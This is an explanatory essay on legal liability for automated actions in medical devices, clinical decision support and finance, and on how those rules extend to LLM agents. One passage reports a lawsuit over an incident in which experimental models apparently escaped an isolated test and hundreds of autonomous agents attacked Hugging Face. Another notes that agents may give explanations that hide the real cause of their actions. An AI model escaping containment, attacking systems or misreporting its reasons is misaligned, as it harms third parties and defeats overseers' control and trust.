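# Existing liability rules for automated actions in clinical and banking software, and what carries over to LLM agents

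## How the law assigns a loss caused by software

Hospitals, banks and trading firms have for years let software take steps with real effects without asking a person first. These automated actions include a pump changing a dose, a payment system moving money and a trading program placing an order. Each field has rules on who bears the loss when an automated action is wrong, and some of those rules are much older than computers. They now have to cover LLM agents as well. An LLM agent is a system built on a large language model (the technology behind chatbots) that chooses its own steps towards a goal and carries them out through other software.

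If an insulin pump that sets its own dose delivers far too much because its glucose sensor has drifted, the patient might pursue the pump's manufacturer, the sensor's manufacturer or the clinic that configured the device. Any of them may reply that she ignored an alarm. If a shopping agent told to watch for cheap flights buys a non-refundable ticket for the wrong week, the airline has done nothing wrong, so the loss must fall on the bank, the company behind the agent or the customer who switched it on. In trading, a common fear is that a broker's program will send the same order thousands of times in a few minutes and leave the firm holding shares it did not want. Here the firm that owns the software is also the one harmed. Its trading partners will want to keep their bargains, so the firm bears the loss unless it can recover it from a supplier, and a regulator may also fine it.

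### Routes to someone who can pay

Negligence is the general route. The patient has to show that the defendant owed her a duty of care, fell short of it, and so caused her a loss of a foreseeable kind. These rules suit the overdose reasonably well but suit the airline ticket and the runaway order badly, because English and American courts are reluctant to award damages in negligence for purely financial loss, without injury or property damage, unless the defendant had taken on some responsibility towards the claimant. This is a large part of why contract and statute decide most questions of liability in banking.

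Under strict product liability, a manufacturer pays if a defect in its product injures someone, however careful the manufacturer was. With software, the first difficulty is deciding whether it counts as a product. According to Whittaker, in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, England's Consumer Protection Act 1987 covers software inside a physical device, such as a pump, but probably not software on its own. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers both.

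Contract law assigns a loss between parties who have dealt with each other, and lets them agree in advance to cap or shift it. Agency law determines whether there was a deal. It binds a principal to what an agent does within its actual authority (what the principal allowed) or its apparent authority (what the principal led the other side to think it had allowed). The doctrine developed for human agents, who owe their principals loyalty and care and whom the principal can sue. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that an AI agent cannot owe duties, so someone else, such as the organisation that deploys it, has to take them on. For transactions between programs, the United Nations' model law on automated contracting binds the user unless the other side knew, or should have known, that the system was acting in an unintended way.

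Sometimes a statute specifies who pays for a loss, an approach called statutory loss allocation. It is common in payment law. If a thief uses your card, the statute divides the loss between you and the bank, and nobody has to prove that the bank was careless. This makes resolving a loss faster and more certain, but the outcome then depends on definitions, such as whether a payment counts as "unauthorised" when the account holder's own software made it.

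The last route is a fine for breaking a regulator's rules. Unlike the other routes, it does not compensate the victim.

### Compensation rules and control rules

Negligence, product liability, contract and statutory allocation all determine who pays for a loss after it has happened. Control rules require a firm to have safeguards in place beforehand, such as a check on every order before it reaches the market or a way to halt the program. The regulator can punish a firm for lacking a required safeguard even if nobody lost anything. Most rules on automated trading are control rules, which makes some sense because the firm usually bears its own trading losses and the public's interest is in an orderly market. The trading cases are therefore more useful for understanding controls than compensation. Control rules can still affect liability, since a firm that ignored a required control will find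 it harder to persuade a court that it took reasonable care.

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, over a July intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that, according to the complaint, about 700 autonomous LLM agents attacked the platform over roughly two and a half days. OpenAI had already acknowledged that experimental models broke out of an isolated test. Bonta is suing under unfair-competition and public-nuisance law. He seeks court orders to change OpenAI's practices, civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, restitution, and the surrender of profits. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI's spokesperson says the suit singles out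 one company for a problem every major laboratory has found. Because the state brought this suit, Hugging Face will probably have to bring its own claim if it wants damages for its costs.

### Why the program cannot pay, and what an LLM agent adds

None of these routes makes the software itself liable. A program is not a legal person, so it owns nothing and nobody can sue it. After Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling, the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A British Columbia tribunal rejected this argument and ordered Air Canada to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars in damages and fees. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) recounts the case as a warning.

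*How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a limited-liability company for each capable agent, so that there is an identifiable entity to sue. In the paper's view, existing doctrines would already make the people behind the company liable in many cases where a human could have prevented the harm. It argues that holding a human accountable deters nothing where prevention was impracticable. That is true, but a victim also wants compensation, and a limited-liability company with little money does not offer much.

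An insulin pump already acts without asking, so autonomy is not new. But the pump's engineers fixed its method in advance, whereas an LLM agent chooses its own. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) say the user keeps "goal autonomy" and hands over "solution autonomy". The user names the goal, and the agent works out how to reach it, may recruit other AI systems to help, and makes the payment or sends the message itself. It can also produce a plausible explanation of why it acted that need not reflect the real cause.

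*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes a small experiment in which the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. Claude found suppliers and adjusted its stock sensibly, but it also sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked. An improved version did better in Anthropic's own offices, but at the *Wall Street Journal* it lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. Nobody could identify one wrong output as the defect. These trials date from 2025 and agents have become much more capable since, so they are better evidence of the kind of failure that can occur than of how often it occurs now.

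Such a system usually involves several parties. A developer builds the model or the software. A deployer, such as a hospital, a bank or a shopping service, uses it for a particular task. The user is the person or firm on whose instructions it acts. (The labels vary. Reed and colleagues call a bank that runs an agent the user, and reserve "deployer" for the firm that adapted the model for banks.) There is often also a third party who had no part in any of this but suffers the result. The developer knows how the model tends to fail but not what people will do with it. The deployer and user know much more about the task than the developer does, but much less about how the model fails.

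### Knowledge and control

Reed and colleagues use this to argue against the way regulation now works. A regulator who makes a firm responsible for an activity assumes that people at the firm can predict its risks, put controls in place, and explain afterwards what went wrong. This kind of accountability, they argue, is only coherent if one party has both the knowledge and the control. An LLM agent weakens both. Its choices are hard to foresee and therefore hard to constrain. Much of what the firm would need to know is with its suppliers, who may keep it confidential or may never have noticed it. Some faults arise only when one supplier's component is combined with another's. The regulated firm is therefore answerable for risks it can neither understand nor control. It also has a reason to monitor its agent less closely, because close monitoring means collecting evidence against itself.

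Yet firms have always been responsible for things they cannot fully predict, such as employees and machines that break. Reed and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that employees are at least unpredictable in familiar ways, while an agent may mistake correlation for cause, or operate with a risk tolerance very different from the firm's without anybody noticing. They add that a firm's legal responsibility for agents and machines was never absolute, since it depends on what was foreseeable and what precautions the firm took.

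Under vicarious liability, an employer pays for a wrong that an employee commits at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong itself. This rule does not cover AI systems because it requires that a person committed the wrong, and an AI system is not a person. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) surveys the work of the legal scholar Anat Lior, who would extend the rule to AI by analogy and make the people behind the system strictly liable, possibly with several principals at once. Comparing AI systems to staff is therefore a decent argument for changing the law, but it describes current law poorly.

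Machines are the closer comparison, and foreseeability does count in cases about them. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) identifies this as the main obstacle to suing users in negligence, because an agent may make hundreds of decisions after a single prompt. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that the defendant must have been able to foresee the kind of harm, but not the precise way it came about. One of the cases it cites is *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963). Workmen had left an open manhole with paraffin lamps around it, a boy knocked a lamp in, and an explosion that nobody could have expected burned him badly. The House of Lords allowed his claim because burns from a lamp were foreseeable. By the same reasoning, once the press has reported agents exceeding their instructions, a deployer takes on that risk even if it could not have known what its own agent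 would do. This looks like the better argument for ordinary deployments, and it gets stronger with each published incident. It is weaker when the harm is of a truly new kind, and weaker still when the deployer is a small business that had no practical means of testing what it bought.

Some duties apply, at least on paper, whether or not the harm was foreseeable. The EU's data protection law makes an organisation responsible for achieving certain outcomes with personal data. When the Dutch tax authority used a scoring system that marked thousands of benefit applicants from minorities as suspected fraudsters, the authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate. The Dutch data protection regulator rejected that argument. Reed and colleagues, who report this case, doubt that such duties are as absolute as they look. Regulators tend to be more lenient with firms that followed official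 guidance, so in practice the duty is closer to one of due diligence.

### The English statement and California's AB 316

*Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* is the most careful recent attempt to apply existing private law to harm caused by AI. Lavy, Munden and colleagues drafted this legal statement after a public consultation, and the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group chaired by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published the final version in July 2026. It covers unintended harm but leaves out data protection and the formation of contracts by AI. It does not bind any court, but judges will probably pay attention to it because hardly any cases have yet tested the subject.

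The drafters think existing law already covers these losses. They expect contracts to allocate most losses within the supply chain, and negligence law to allocate most losses between parties with no contract. According to the wording quoted in Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, a developer or deployer is "highly likely" to be liable for what an AI system does on its own, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. Much then depends on how broadly a court defines the "kind" of act. For example, anyone could foresee that an agent might buy something its owner did not want, but perhaps not that it would order live fish.

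A developer's liability depends on how general its product is. Whittaker, who sat on the expert group, explains that the maker of a narrowly targeted application is likely to be liable for foreseeable harm, while the developer of a general-purpose model mostly will not be liable for uses it could not foresee. Because LLM agents are built largely on general-purpose models, more of the risk shifts to the deployer.

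Some of the more useful material was added after the consultation draft. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) highlights non-delegable duties, which a party cannot hand to anyone else, such as a hospital's duty to treat its patients safely. A hospital with such a duty is likely to be liable for harm from an AI system even if it was not negligent in using one. This is close to strict liability, which vicarious liability cannot provide, but it applies only where such a duty already exists. Where several parties' failings combined to cause damage, the final text also allows a claimant, in limited circumstances, to show that one party's breach "materially contributed" to it. This could help when fault is spread along a supply chain. A claimant who kept using the system after errors emerged may recover less. The drafters concede that causation may still be hard to prove when the system's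 reasoning is opaque, and the Law Gazette reports their warning that "liability gaps" may emerge in such cases.

California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, added section 1714.46 to the state's Civil Code. Under that section, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue, as a defence, that the system caused the plaintiff's harm autonomously. The bill was largely a precaution, since the Senate Judiciary Committee knew of no defendant who had won with that argument. Two industry groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, objected that courts might read the bill as excluding any evidence about how an AI system behaved. The California Legislature (2025) describes amendments made in September 2025 as clarifying this point. The final text expressly allows evidence on causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of others.

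The plaintiff therefore has to prove the same things as before. If the shopping agent's customer sues in California, the company that sold the agent cannot defend itself by saying that the agent bought the ticket on its own. The company can still argue that nobody could have foreseen such a purchase, that the customer's instructions were to blame, or that the developer of the underlying model was at fault.

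## Insulin pumps that set their own dose

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood sugar, so they have to inject or pump it in. Too much can leave a person unconscious within an hour or two, and too little for long enough can cause diabetic ketoacidosis, a build-up of acid in the blood. Both can be fatal. Patients once worked out every dose themselves, but an automated pump now does much of this work, every few minutes, day and night, without anyone approving the individual doses. Manufacturers have to tell the regulator when a device may have seriously hurt someone, so the public record of how these automated actions go wrong is unusually good.

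### How a wrong reading becomes a wrong dose

The system has three parts, often from different companies. A sensor under the skin estimates the patient's glucose (blood sugar). A dosing algorithm, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) calls a controller, uses recent readings to calculate how much insulin to give, then sends a command to a pump. In most systems the patient still has to announce meals, but the controller raises, lowers or stops the background flow of insulin (the basal rate) without the patient confirming each change, and some controllers add extra doses to correct a high reading.

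A correction dose is the glucose reading minus the target, divided by the amount that one unit of insulin lowers the patient's glucose. If a patient's target is 110 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), one unit lowers her glucose by 50, and her true glucose is 150, she needs (150 − 110) / 50 = 0.8 units. If the sensor has drifted and reads 230, the same formula gives 2.4 units, which would lower her glucose by 120, to 30, a level at which people have seizures.

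Real controllers are more cautious than this. Control-IQ, made by the Californian company Tandem Diabetes Care, gives only 60% of the calculated correction, and at most once an hour. Here it would deliver 1.44 units and leave her at 78, which is fine. But if the sensor keeps reading 80 too high, the controller will keep adjusting until the reading reaches 110, when her true glucose is 30. In practice, food and earlier doses also affect her glucose, and she may well feel ill and check it. This kind of feedback can compensate well for an unusually long walk or a badly estimated meal, but it cannot correct an error in the measurement it depends on. When the FDA first authorised Control-IQ, it warned that incorrect calculations and commands "can still occur", as MobiHealthNews reported.

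### Device classes and routes to market

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. Class I devices, such as elastic bandages, only have to meet general rules on matters like labelling. Class II devices, such as powered wheelchairs, must also meet "special controls". Class III devices, such as replacement heart valves, sustain life or carry a potentially unreasonable risk.

Premarket approval is the more demanding route and is meant for Class III devices. The manufacturer submits its studies, design, manufacturing methods and labelling, and the FDA decides whether they give reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective. The average review takes 1,200 hours, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc.* (2008). The 510(k) route, named after a section of the statute, requires only that a new device be "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market.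 The U.S. Supreme Court's *Medtronic, Inc. v. Lohr* (1996) gives the average for that review as 20 hours. Both figures come from congressional hearings in 1987, so they are a better guide to the difference between the routes than to the FDA's current workload. In 2005 the agency cleared 3,148 devices through 510(k) and gave premarket approval to 32.

A new device with no existing device to compare it to is automatically in Class III, even if it is fairly harmless. Through the De Novo route, the manufacturer can ask the FDA to put the device in Class I or II instead. If the FDA agrees, competitors can then use 510(k) by comparing their products with that device.

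Automated dosing has moved to a lower device class by this route. Older continuous glucose sensors were in Class III and needed premarket approval, according to T1D Exchange, a diabetes research organisation. The FDA later put a new generation of sensors in Class II. In July 2019 Tandem asked the FDA to put Control-IQ in Class II as well, and the FDA agreed that December. The FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) codified the decision as 21 CFR 862.1356. Rivals have since used the 510(k) process. The FDA (2025) cleared a version of the algorithm in Insulet's Omnipod 5 pump in December 2025, and the FDA's *510(k) Clearance Letter* (2026) cleared Medtronic software that acts on predicted low glucose.

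Software that decides how much of a potentially lethal drug to give is now in the same device class as a powered wheelchair. Some software that only advises a clinician is not subject to device rules at all. The special controls for dosing software are quite demanding. The manufacturer needs clinical data from the kind of patients who will use the controller, and a study showing that they can operate it safely. It must specify how well a connected sensor and pump must perform, and the controller may normally work only with sensors and pumps that the FDA has cleared for the purpose. The manufacturer must also show that treatment stays safe when the connection drops and when it comes back.

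When a system combines parts from several companies, the controller's manufacturer must have a plan that assigns responsibility for complaints, investigations and injury reports among the makers of the connected devices. The plan does not settle who compensates an injured patient, but it makes it harder for each company to assume that another is investigating the accident.

The rule sets no maximum dose. It repeatedly requires whatever is "appropriate, as determined by FDA", which leaves the numbers to the manufacturer's design and the agency's review of it, and this vagueness matters in court.

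### Limits, suspensions and fallbacks

Pumps let the patient or clinician set a maximum single dose, and controllers add their own limits, such as Control-IQ's hourly limit. These limits cap the damage one bad calculation can do, even if nobody knows why the dose is wrong.

Many systems also stop insulin when glucose is low. The FDA's *Product Classification* database has a separate category for controllers that suspend and resume delivery at set thresholds. Suspension protects well against an ordinary overdose, but much less well when the sensor reads 80 mg/dL too high, because the controller still receives a reading of 150 when the patient's true glucose falls to 70. The suspension relies on the same sensor that caused the overdose. A finger-prick test doesn't depend on that sensor, but someone has to decide to do one.

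If the sensor signal disappears altogether, the controller can switch to a simpler mode. The Omnipod 5 clearance file, reproduced by Innolitics, describes a limited mode that starts after 20 minutes without sensor data. The pump then keeps delivering insulin, but at no more than the patient's preprogrammed basal rate, until valid readings return. This is an example of a safe state, a condition chosen so that stopping the automation does little harm.

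Even so, bugs can occur in the switch between modes. In February 2025 Tandem began recalling pump software that miscalculated the glucose trend across a gap in the data if the reading on either side was above 255 mg/dL. The pump could then give too much or too little insulin. The recall affected only 85 units, according to the FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Tandem Mobi Insulin Pump with Interoperable Technology* (2025). Tandem told users to turn off automated dosing and return to their programmed rates.

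Finally, 21 CFR 862.1356 requires the controller to keep a log of its commands and the confirmations it receives, malfunctions, alarms and whether anyone acknowledged them, and every lost or restored connection. Using this log and the sensor readings, an investigator could usually tell whether a patient got too much insulin because the sensor misread, the controller miscalculated or the pump failed to carry out a command. The log cannot show the patient's actual glucose level unless she did a finger-prick test at the time.

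### A drained battery and three million sensors

On 12 February 2024 Tandem released version 2.7 of an iPhone app that displays information from its t:slim X2 pump and gives the user limited control over it. The app could crash repeatedly, with the phone's operating system relaunching it each time. This increased Bluetooth traffic with the pump, which drained the pump's battery until it shut off and stopped delivering insulin. The FDA's *Tandem Diabetes Care, Inc. Recalls Version 2.7 of the Apple iOS t:connect* lists 85,863 devices recalled in the United States and 224 reported injuries by 15 April, with no deaths. The dosing algorithm worked as designed, and the fault was in an accessory that most people would not think of as part of the treatment.

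Tandem issued version 2.7.1 in March to fix the fault, but some batteries kept draining, and it did not issue a further fix, version 2.8.2, until 20 August. In an update that month, Tandem Diabetes Care (2024) counted 107 confirmed adverse events, including two hospitalisations. This was less than half the FDA's earlier count because Tandem included only cases with confirmed high blood sugar or a need for medical intervention.

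In the more lethal failure, some of Abbott Diabetes Care's FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus sensors gave readings below the patient's true glucose. Abbott warned customers in November 2025, and by 7 January 2026 it had reported 860 serious injuries and seven deaths worldwide, according to the FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall*. HealthDay's *Millions of Abbott Glucose Sensors Recalled After Faulty Readings Linked to Deaths* reports that about 3 million sensors were involved, and that about 60 of the injuries and none of the deaths were in the United States.

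The FDA warns that patients who see a false low reading may eat too much carbohydrate or skip insulin. It does not say how many of the people hurt had a pump that acted on the readings automatically. A controller given the same readings would also wrongly withhold insulin. An earlier recall of Libre 3 sensors, described in the FDA's *Continuous Glucose Monitoring (CGM) Sensor Recall*, concerned readings that were too high. On an automated pump, that error leads to the overdose in the worked example.

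A newer recall suggests that stopping insulin delivery is not always the safe option. Tandem's Mobi pump could detect a blockage in the insulin line where there was none. Ticong (2026), in *Tandem Mobi Insulin Pump Recall*, reports 1,248 serious injuries and no deaths by 28 October 2026. According to Newsroom America's *FDA* (2026), the pump suspends delivery when it detects a blockage, and delivery stays off until the user acknowledges the alarm and restarts it. Suspending delivery protects someone with low glucose but harms them if it lasts too long, and someone asleep may not restart the pump for hours.

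### Reports, recalls and changes approved in advance

These totals come from reports that manufacturers must file with the FDA when their device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that probably would if it happened again. Because "may have" is enough to require a report, a report doesn't prove that the device was to blame. Some injuries also go unreported. And without knowing how many people used a device, and for how long, nobody can calculate a rate from the count. The 1,248 Mobi reports therefore don't show that the Mobi is more dangerous than the Libre 3.

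Users don't always have to return a recalled product. Tandem's app recall was a "correction", which users carried out by installing an update. The FDA put all the recalls for which figures are given above in Class I, its most serious category. (Device classes run the other way, with Class I the lowest risk.) A recall can get a dangerous product out of use quickly, but injured users don't receive damages through it.

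Software also changes far more often than a heart valve. A manufacturer normally needs new FDA clearance or approval for a change that could significantly affect safety. In December 2022 Congress created an alternative, the predetermined change control plan, in which the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and what could go wrong. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, later changes that stay within the plan need no new submission. For example, a company might get permission to retrain its glucose-prediction model on new data as long as accuracy stays above an agreed level in every age group.

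This is a sensible way to handle frequent updates, but it depends heavily on the tests in the plan. The FDA's database lists "software design change" as the cause of both the app recall and the 2025 recall of 85 units. A plan that tested only dosing accuracy would not have caught the fault that made the app crash and drain the battery.

### Who can sue in the United States

An injured patient will usually sue under state law, for negligence or for a defective product. The manufacturer's best defence is often preemption, the doctrine by which federal law displaces state claims. The Medical Device Amendments of 1976 bar states from imposing device safety requirements that are "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. Whether this stops a lawsuit depends heavily on how the device came to market.

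Lora Lohr depended on a Medtronic pacemaker, which failed in 1990 and left her needing emergency surgery. Her doctor thought the likely cause was a defective lead, the wire that carries the signal to the heart. The lead had come to market through 510(k) clearance. The U.S. Supreme Court let her design claim go ahead, agreeing with the court below that 510(k) is "focused on equivalence, not safety". The FDA had never required the lead to take any particular form, so state law had no federal design requirement to contradict. The FDA's letter had warned Medtronic not to present the clearance as official approval.

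Charles Riegel was injured in 1996 when a Medtronic catheter burst in his coronary artery. His doctor had inflated it to ten atmospheres, above the label's limit of eight, and had used it in a kind of artery that the label warned against. The Riegels lost because the catheter had premarket approval, not because of how the doctor had used it. The U.S. Supreme Court held that this approval imposes federal requirements specific to the device. A jury that found the approved design or label inadequate would be adding to those requirements, so the statute barred the claims. The Congressional Research Service's *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc* records an eight-to-one vote.

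The argument for this result is that the FDA weighs the patients a device will help against those it will hurt, whereas a jury sees only someone who was hurt. Justice Ginsburg, dissenting, replied that Congress had passed the 1976 law to protect patients after the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device linked to infections and deaths, and had provided no federal compensation to replace the lawsuits. She quoted a former FDA chief counsel who thought that even the most thorough review could miss problems. This is a strong point for dosing software, because a review before launch is unlikely to reproduce every combination of pump, phone and operating system that might occur among 85,863 recalled devices.

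A patient whose device has premarket approval can still bring a "parallel" claim based on a breach of the federal rules, for example that the pump did not match its approved design. In 2018 a federal judge dismissed most claims over a Medtronic insulin pump but let those about manufacturing defects and the infusion set continue, according to HarrisMartin's *Majority of Medtronic Insulin Pump Claims Preempted, Federal Judge Rules* (2018). Hudson (2026) describes Gallego v. Tandem, in which a man's Class III pump sounded an alarm that insulin delivery had stopped. A Tandem representative confirmed this and told him to replace the cartridge, and he died later that day. In March 2025 the court permanently dismissed most of his estate's claims but allowed an amended complaint.

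Courts often decide preemption at the start of a case, before the patient has a right to the manufacturer's internal documents. She therefore has to identify the federal rule the company broke without the records that would show the violation.

Neither decision clearly covers newer controllers. Many came through 510(k), like the lead in Lohr, but they must also meet special controls that the FDA wrote for their type. Dickson v. Dexcom (2024), a case about a glucose sensor, was the first in which a court held that special controls from a De Novo classification preempt state claims. Tauber (2024), writing on a blog for lawyers who defend manufacturers, quotes the court's description of these controls as "device-specific label and design requirements". FMG Law's *A De Novo Look at the FDA's De Novo Classification Process* covers two other cases, Desch and Tuttle v. Dexcom, in which the judges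 declined to find preemption so early in the litigation.

Courts should probably decide preemption for controllers claim by claim. The rule lists the events that a log must store, so a patient who argues that the log should have stored more is asking for a requirement beyond the rule. But the rule does not specify how to calculate a dose. A patient who argues that the algorithm reacted recklessly to an implausible jump in readings does not contradict any specific requirement, and her position looks much like Lohr's. If courts instead follow Dickson broadly, manufacturers of Class II controllers will get much of the protection of premarket approval without going through it.

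Preemption protects the manufacturer and not the clinic. If a clinician programmed the wrong basal rate, the patient can bring an ordinary malpractice claim.

### The European directive

In the EU, a regulator's clearance does not block a product liability claim, and Directive 2024/2853 makes these claims easier to win. It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Pumps sold earlier stay under the 1985 directive, which left it unclear whether software alone was a product.

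The new directive makes clear that software is a product whether it comes inside a pump, as a download or through the cloud, so the developer of a dosing app counts as a manufacturer. Liability is strict. If a defective sensor and a defective controller both contributed to an overdose, the patient can recover the whole loss from either manufacturer, and the two can then divide it between them. If a manufacturer is outside the EU, the patient can sue its importer or authorised representative. Manufacturers also remain liable for defects caused by updates under their control, or by a failure to supply updates needed for safety. This rule would clearly cover a release like Tandem's version 2.7.

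The patient still has to prove a defect, her injury and the link between them, but the directive helps her get evidence. Once she has presented enough to make her claim plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence it holds, which for a pump should include the event log. Disclosure is limited to what is necessary and proportionate, with protection for trade secrets.

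The directive also requires a court to presume a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence, if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the injury. The court must presume causation if the product was defective and the injury is of a kind that such a defect typically causes. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant need only show that a defect, or the causal link, is likely. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

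A pump that shuts down because an app has drained its battery looks like an obvious malfunction. A drifting sensor is harder to prove defective, since every sensor has some error and patients throw theirs away after a couple of weeks. In a 2015 case about Boston Scientific pacemakers and defibrillators, the EU's Court of Justice held that a court may treat a device as defective because it belongs to a group with a potential defect, without proof that the particular device was faulty. A patient who wore a sensor from a recalled batch could argue the same, though a sensor she can check with a finger-prick test differs from an implant in the chest.

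The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data, but not purely financial loss, so a customer could not use it to recover the price of an unwanted airline ticket. A manufacturer can also avoid liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless the member state has removed that defence.

It also depends on national legislation, which member states must have in place by 9 December 2026. If a state is late, a patient cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company, although national courts must interpret existing law to fit the directive as far as they can. France adopted the 1985 directive almost ten years late.

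## Software that advises a clinician

Hospitals also use clinical decision support, which is software that recommends a diagnosis or treatment and leaves the decision to a doctor or nurse. In December 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act removed some of this software from the US legal definition of a medical device, provided that a clinician can check the basis of the advice. That condition also affects who is held responsible when the advice is wrong.

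### The four criteria

The exemption covers only software that meets four criteria, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency reads them.

1. The software must not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a diagnostic test, or a "pattern", which means repeated measurements. A single glucose result from a laboratory is acceptable, but the stream of readings from a continuous glucose sensor is not.
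2. It must work with medical information, such as a patient's symptoms and test results or published treatment guidelines.
3. It must support or give recommendations to a health professional. Software that advises patients is a device, and so is software that issues a specific directive.
4. The professional must be able to review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

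To meet the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that developers explain in plain language how they built and tested the algorithm and whose data they used. The software should also show which facts about the patient it used and which were missing. Software for urgent decisions fails this criterion because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review it.

An official said at an FDA town hall in March 2026 that software built on a large language model can qualify if it lets the clinician review the basis for its recommendations (transcript, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*). This may be hard to achieve, because the model's explanation may not give the real cause of a recommendation, and a clinician who checks such an explanation has not reviewed the basis.

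### What changed in January 2026

Under its 2022 guidance, the FDA expected software to offer a list of options, even where only one made medical sense. The agency was still defending this stricter approach in January 2025, when it denied a petition challenging the policy, according to the National Law Review. Under new guidance, issued on 6 January 2026 and reissued with minor corrections on 29 January, the FDA tolerates a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. For example, software may now name one antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and past antibiotics. A single risk score can qualify in the same way.

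Such software still fails the third criterion and so remains a device, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against it (a policy called enforcement discretion). *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, a briefing by the law firm Cooley, treats this software as "non-device". That overstates its legal security, because the FDA can drop a policy of non-enforcement fairly easily, whereas to remove the statutory exemption the government must find, after public comment, that the software is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

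The FDA also moved its objection to time-critical software from the third criterion to the fourth. Enforcement discretion excuses only a failure of the third criterion, so it doesn't cover software that gives a single urgent recommendation, which now fails the fourth as well. The law firm Covington thinks the FDA's overall approach is unchanged, and complains that the agency has defined neither "time critical" nor "clinically appropriate".

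### A sepsis warning built in two ways

Suppose a hospital wants software that warns staff about sepsis, an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs and can kill quickly. The first version reads every inpatient's heart rate and blood oxygen each hour and alerts a nurse when the readings suggest sepsis. This version is a regulated device. The hourly readings are a pattern, the alert is a specific diagnostic output, and the nurse has to act fast, so the software fails the first, third and fourth criteria. Replacing the hourly readings with occasional laboratory results would fix only the first failure. The FDA's list of devices includes software that analyses patient information to detect a life-threatening condition "such as stroke or sepsis" and raises an alarm. TechTarget reported that sepsis prediction was already on the 2022 list.

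The second version runs when a patient is about to go home. It uses her age, diagnoses, past infections and latest laboratory results to assess whether she is at high risk of sepsis over the next three months. It then lists follow-up options, such as a clinic visit within a week, cites the studies behind them, and shows which results affected the assessment and which were missing. The doctor has time to read all this and disagree. This version probably meets all four criteria. If it gave only a risk score, it would probably come under enforcement discretion instead. The FDA gives no example of an exempt sepsis tool, so this is an argument by analogy. The closest example is software that estimates a patient's risk of death and complications 90 days and one year after a lung transplant.

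A tool that lists possible diagnoses before the doctors' morning round would be harder to classify. At the town hall, the FDA said that use in acute care does not by itself make software a device, and that some software that gives warnings about the next 24 hours might not be a device either. The classification depends on whether the doctor has time to consider the basis of the advice, and doctors often don't have that time when they suspect sepsis.

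The company that makes the ward alarm has to take it through one of the FDA's routes to market and then report serious injuries, but the discharge tool is exempt from both requirements. Exempt software therefore has no public injury reports like those for insulin pumps, and patients depend much more on the clinician to notice bad advice.

### Why the claim starts with the clinician

Suppose a discharge tool rates a patient as low risk because a blood test is missing from her record. The doctor sends her home without follow-up, and she dies of sepsis. In a malpractice claim, which is a form of negligence claim, the main dispute will probably be whether the doctor fell below the standard of care.

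*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) explains that the standard of care has traditionally meant the skill and knowledge that other physicians normally have. Expert witnesses for each side tell the jury what doctors usually do. In some states, jurors now consider what a reasonable physician would have done, which gives them more freedom to find the usual practice careless. Under either test, the doctor will struggle to blame the software, because it is exempt on the assumption that she could check its advice. If the screen showed that the blood test was missing, the family's lawyer will ask why she did not order one.

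The standard of care can also change as tools improve. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* describes an emerging argument that a doctor could be negligent for not using an accurate AI tool that would have prevented an error.

The developer may be able to use the learned intermediary doctrine as a defense. Under this doctrine, the maker of a prescription drug or device meets its duty to warn by adequately warning the doctor, and does not have to warn the patient. The rationale is that the doctor knows the patient and can weigh the risks for that patient. The name comes from Sterling Drug v. Cornish (1966), a federal appeal about a drug that damaged a patient's eyesight. The doctrine doesn't protect a company that gave doctors poor warnings, and it generally isn't a defense to a claim that the product itself was badly designed.

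Courts developed the doctrine for prescription products, so it is unclear whether they would extend it to software that is not legally a device. If they do, the disclosures about data, testing and missing inputs that developers make to meet the fourth criterion will help them both by earning the exemption and by serving as warnings to the doctor. But developers of exempt software will probably find it hard to argue preemption, because there are no federal device requirements for a state claim to contradict.

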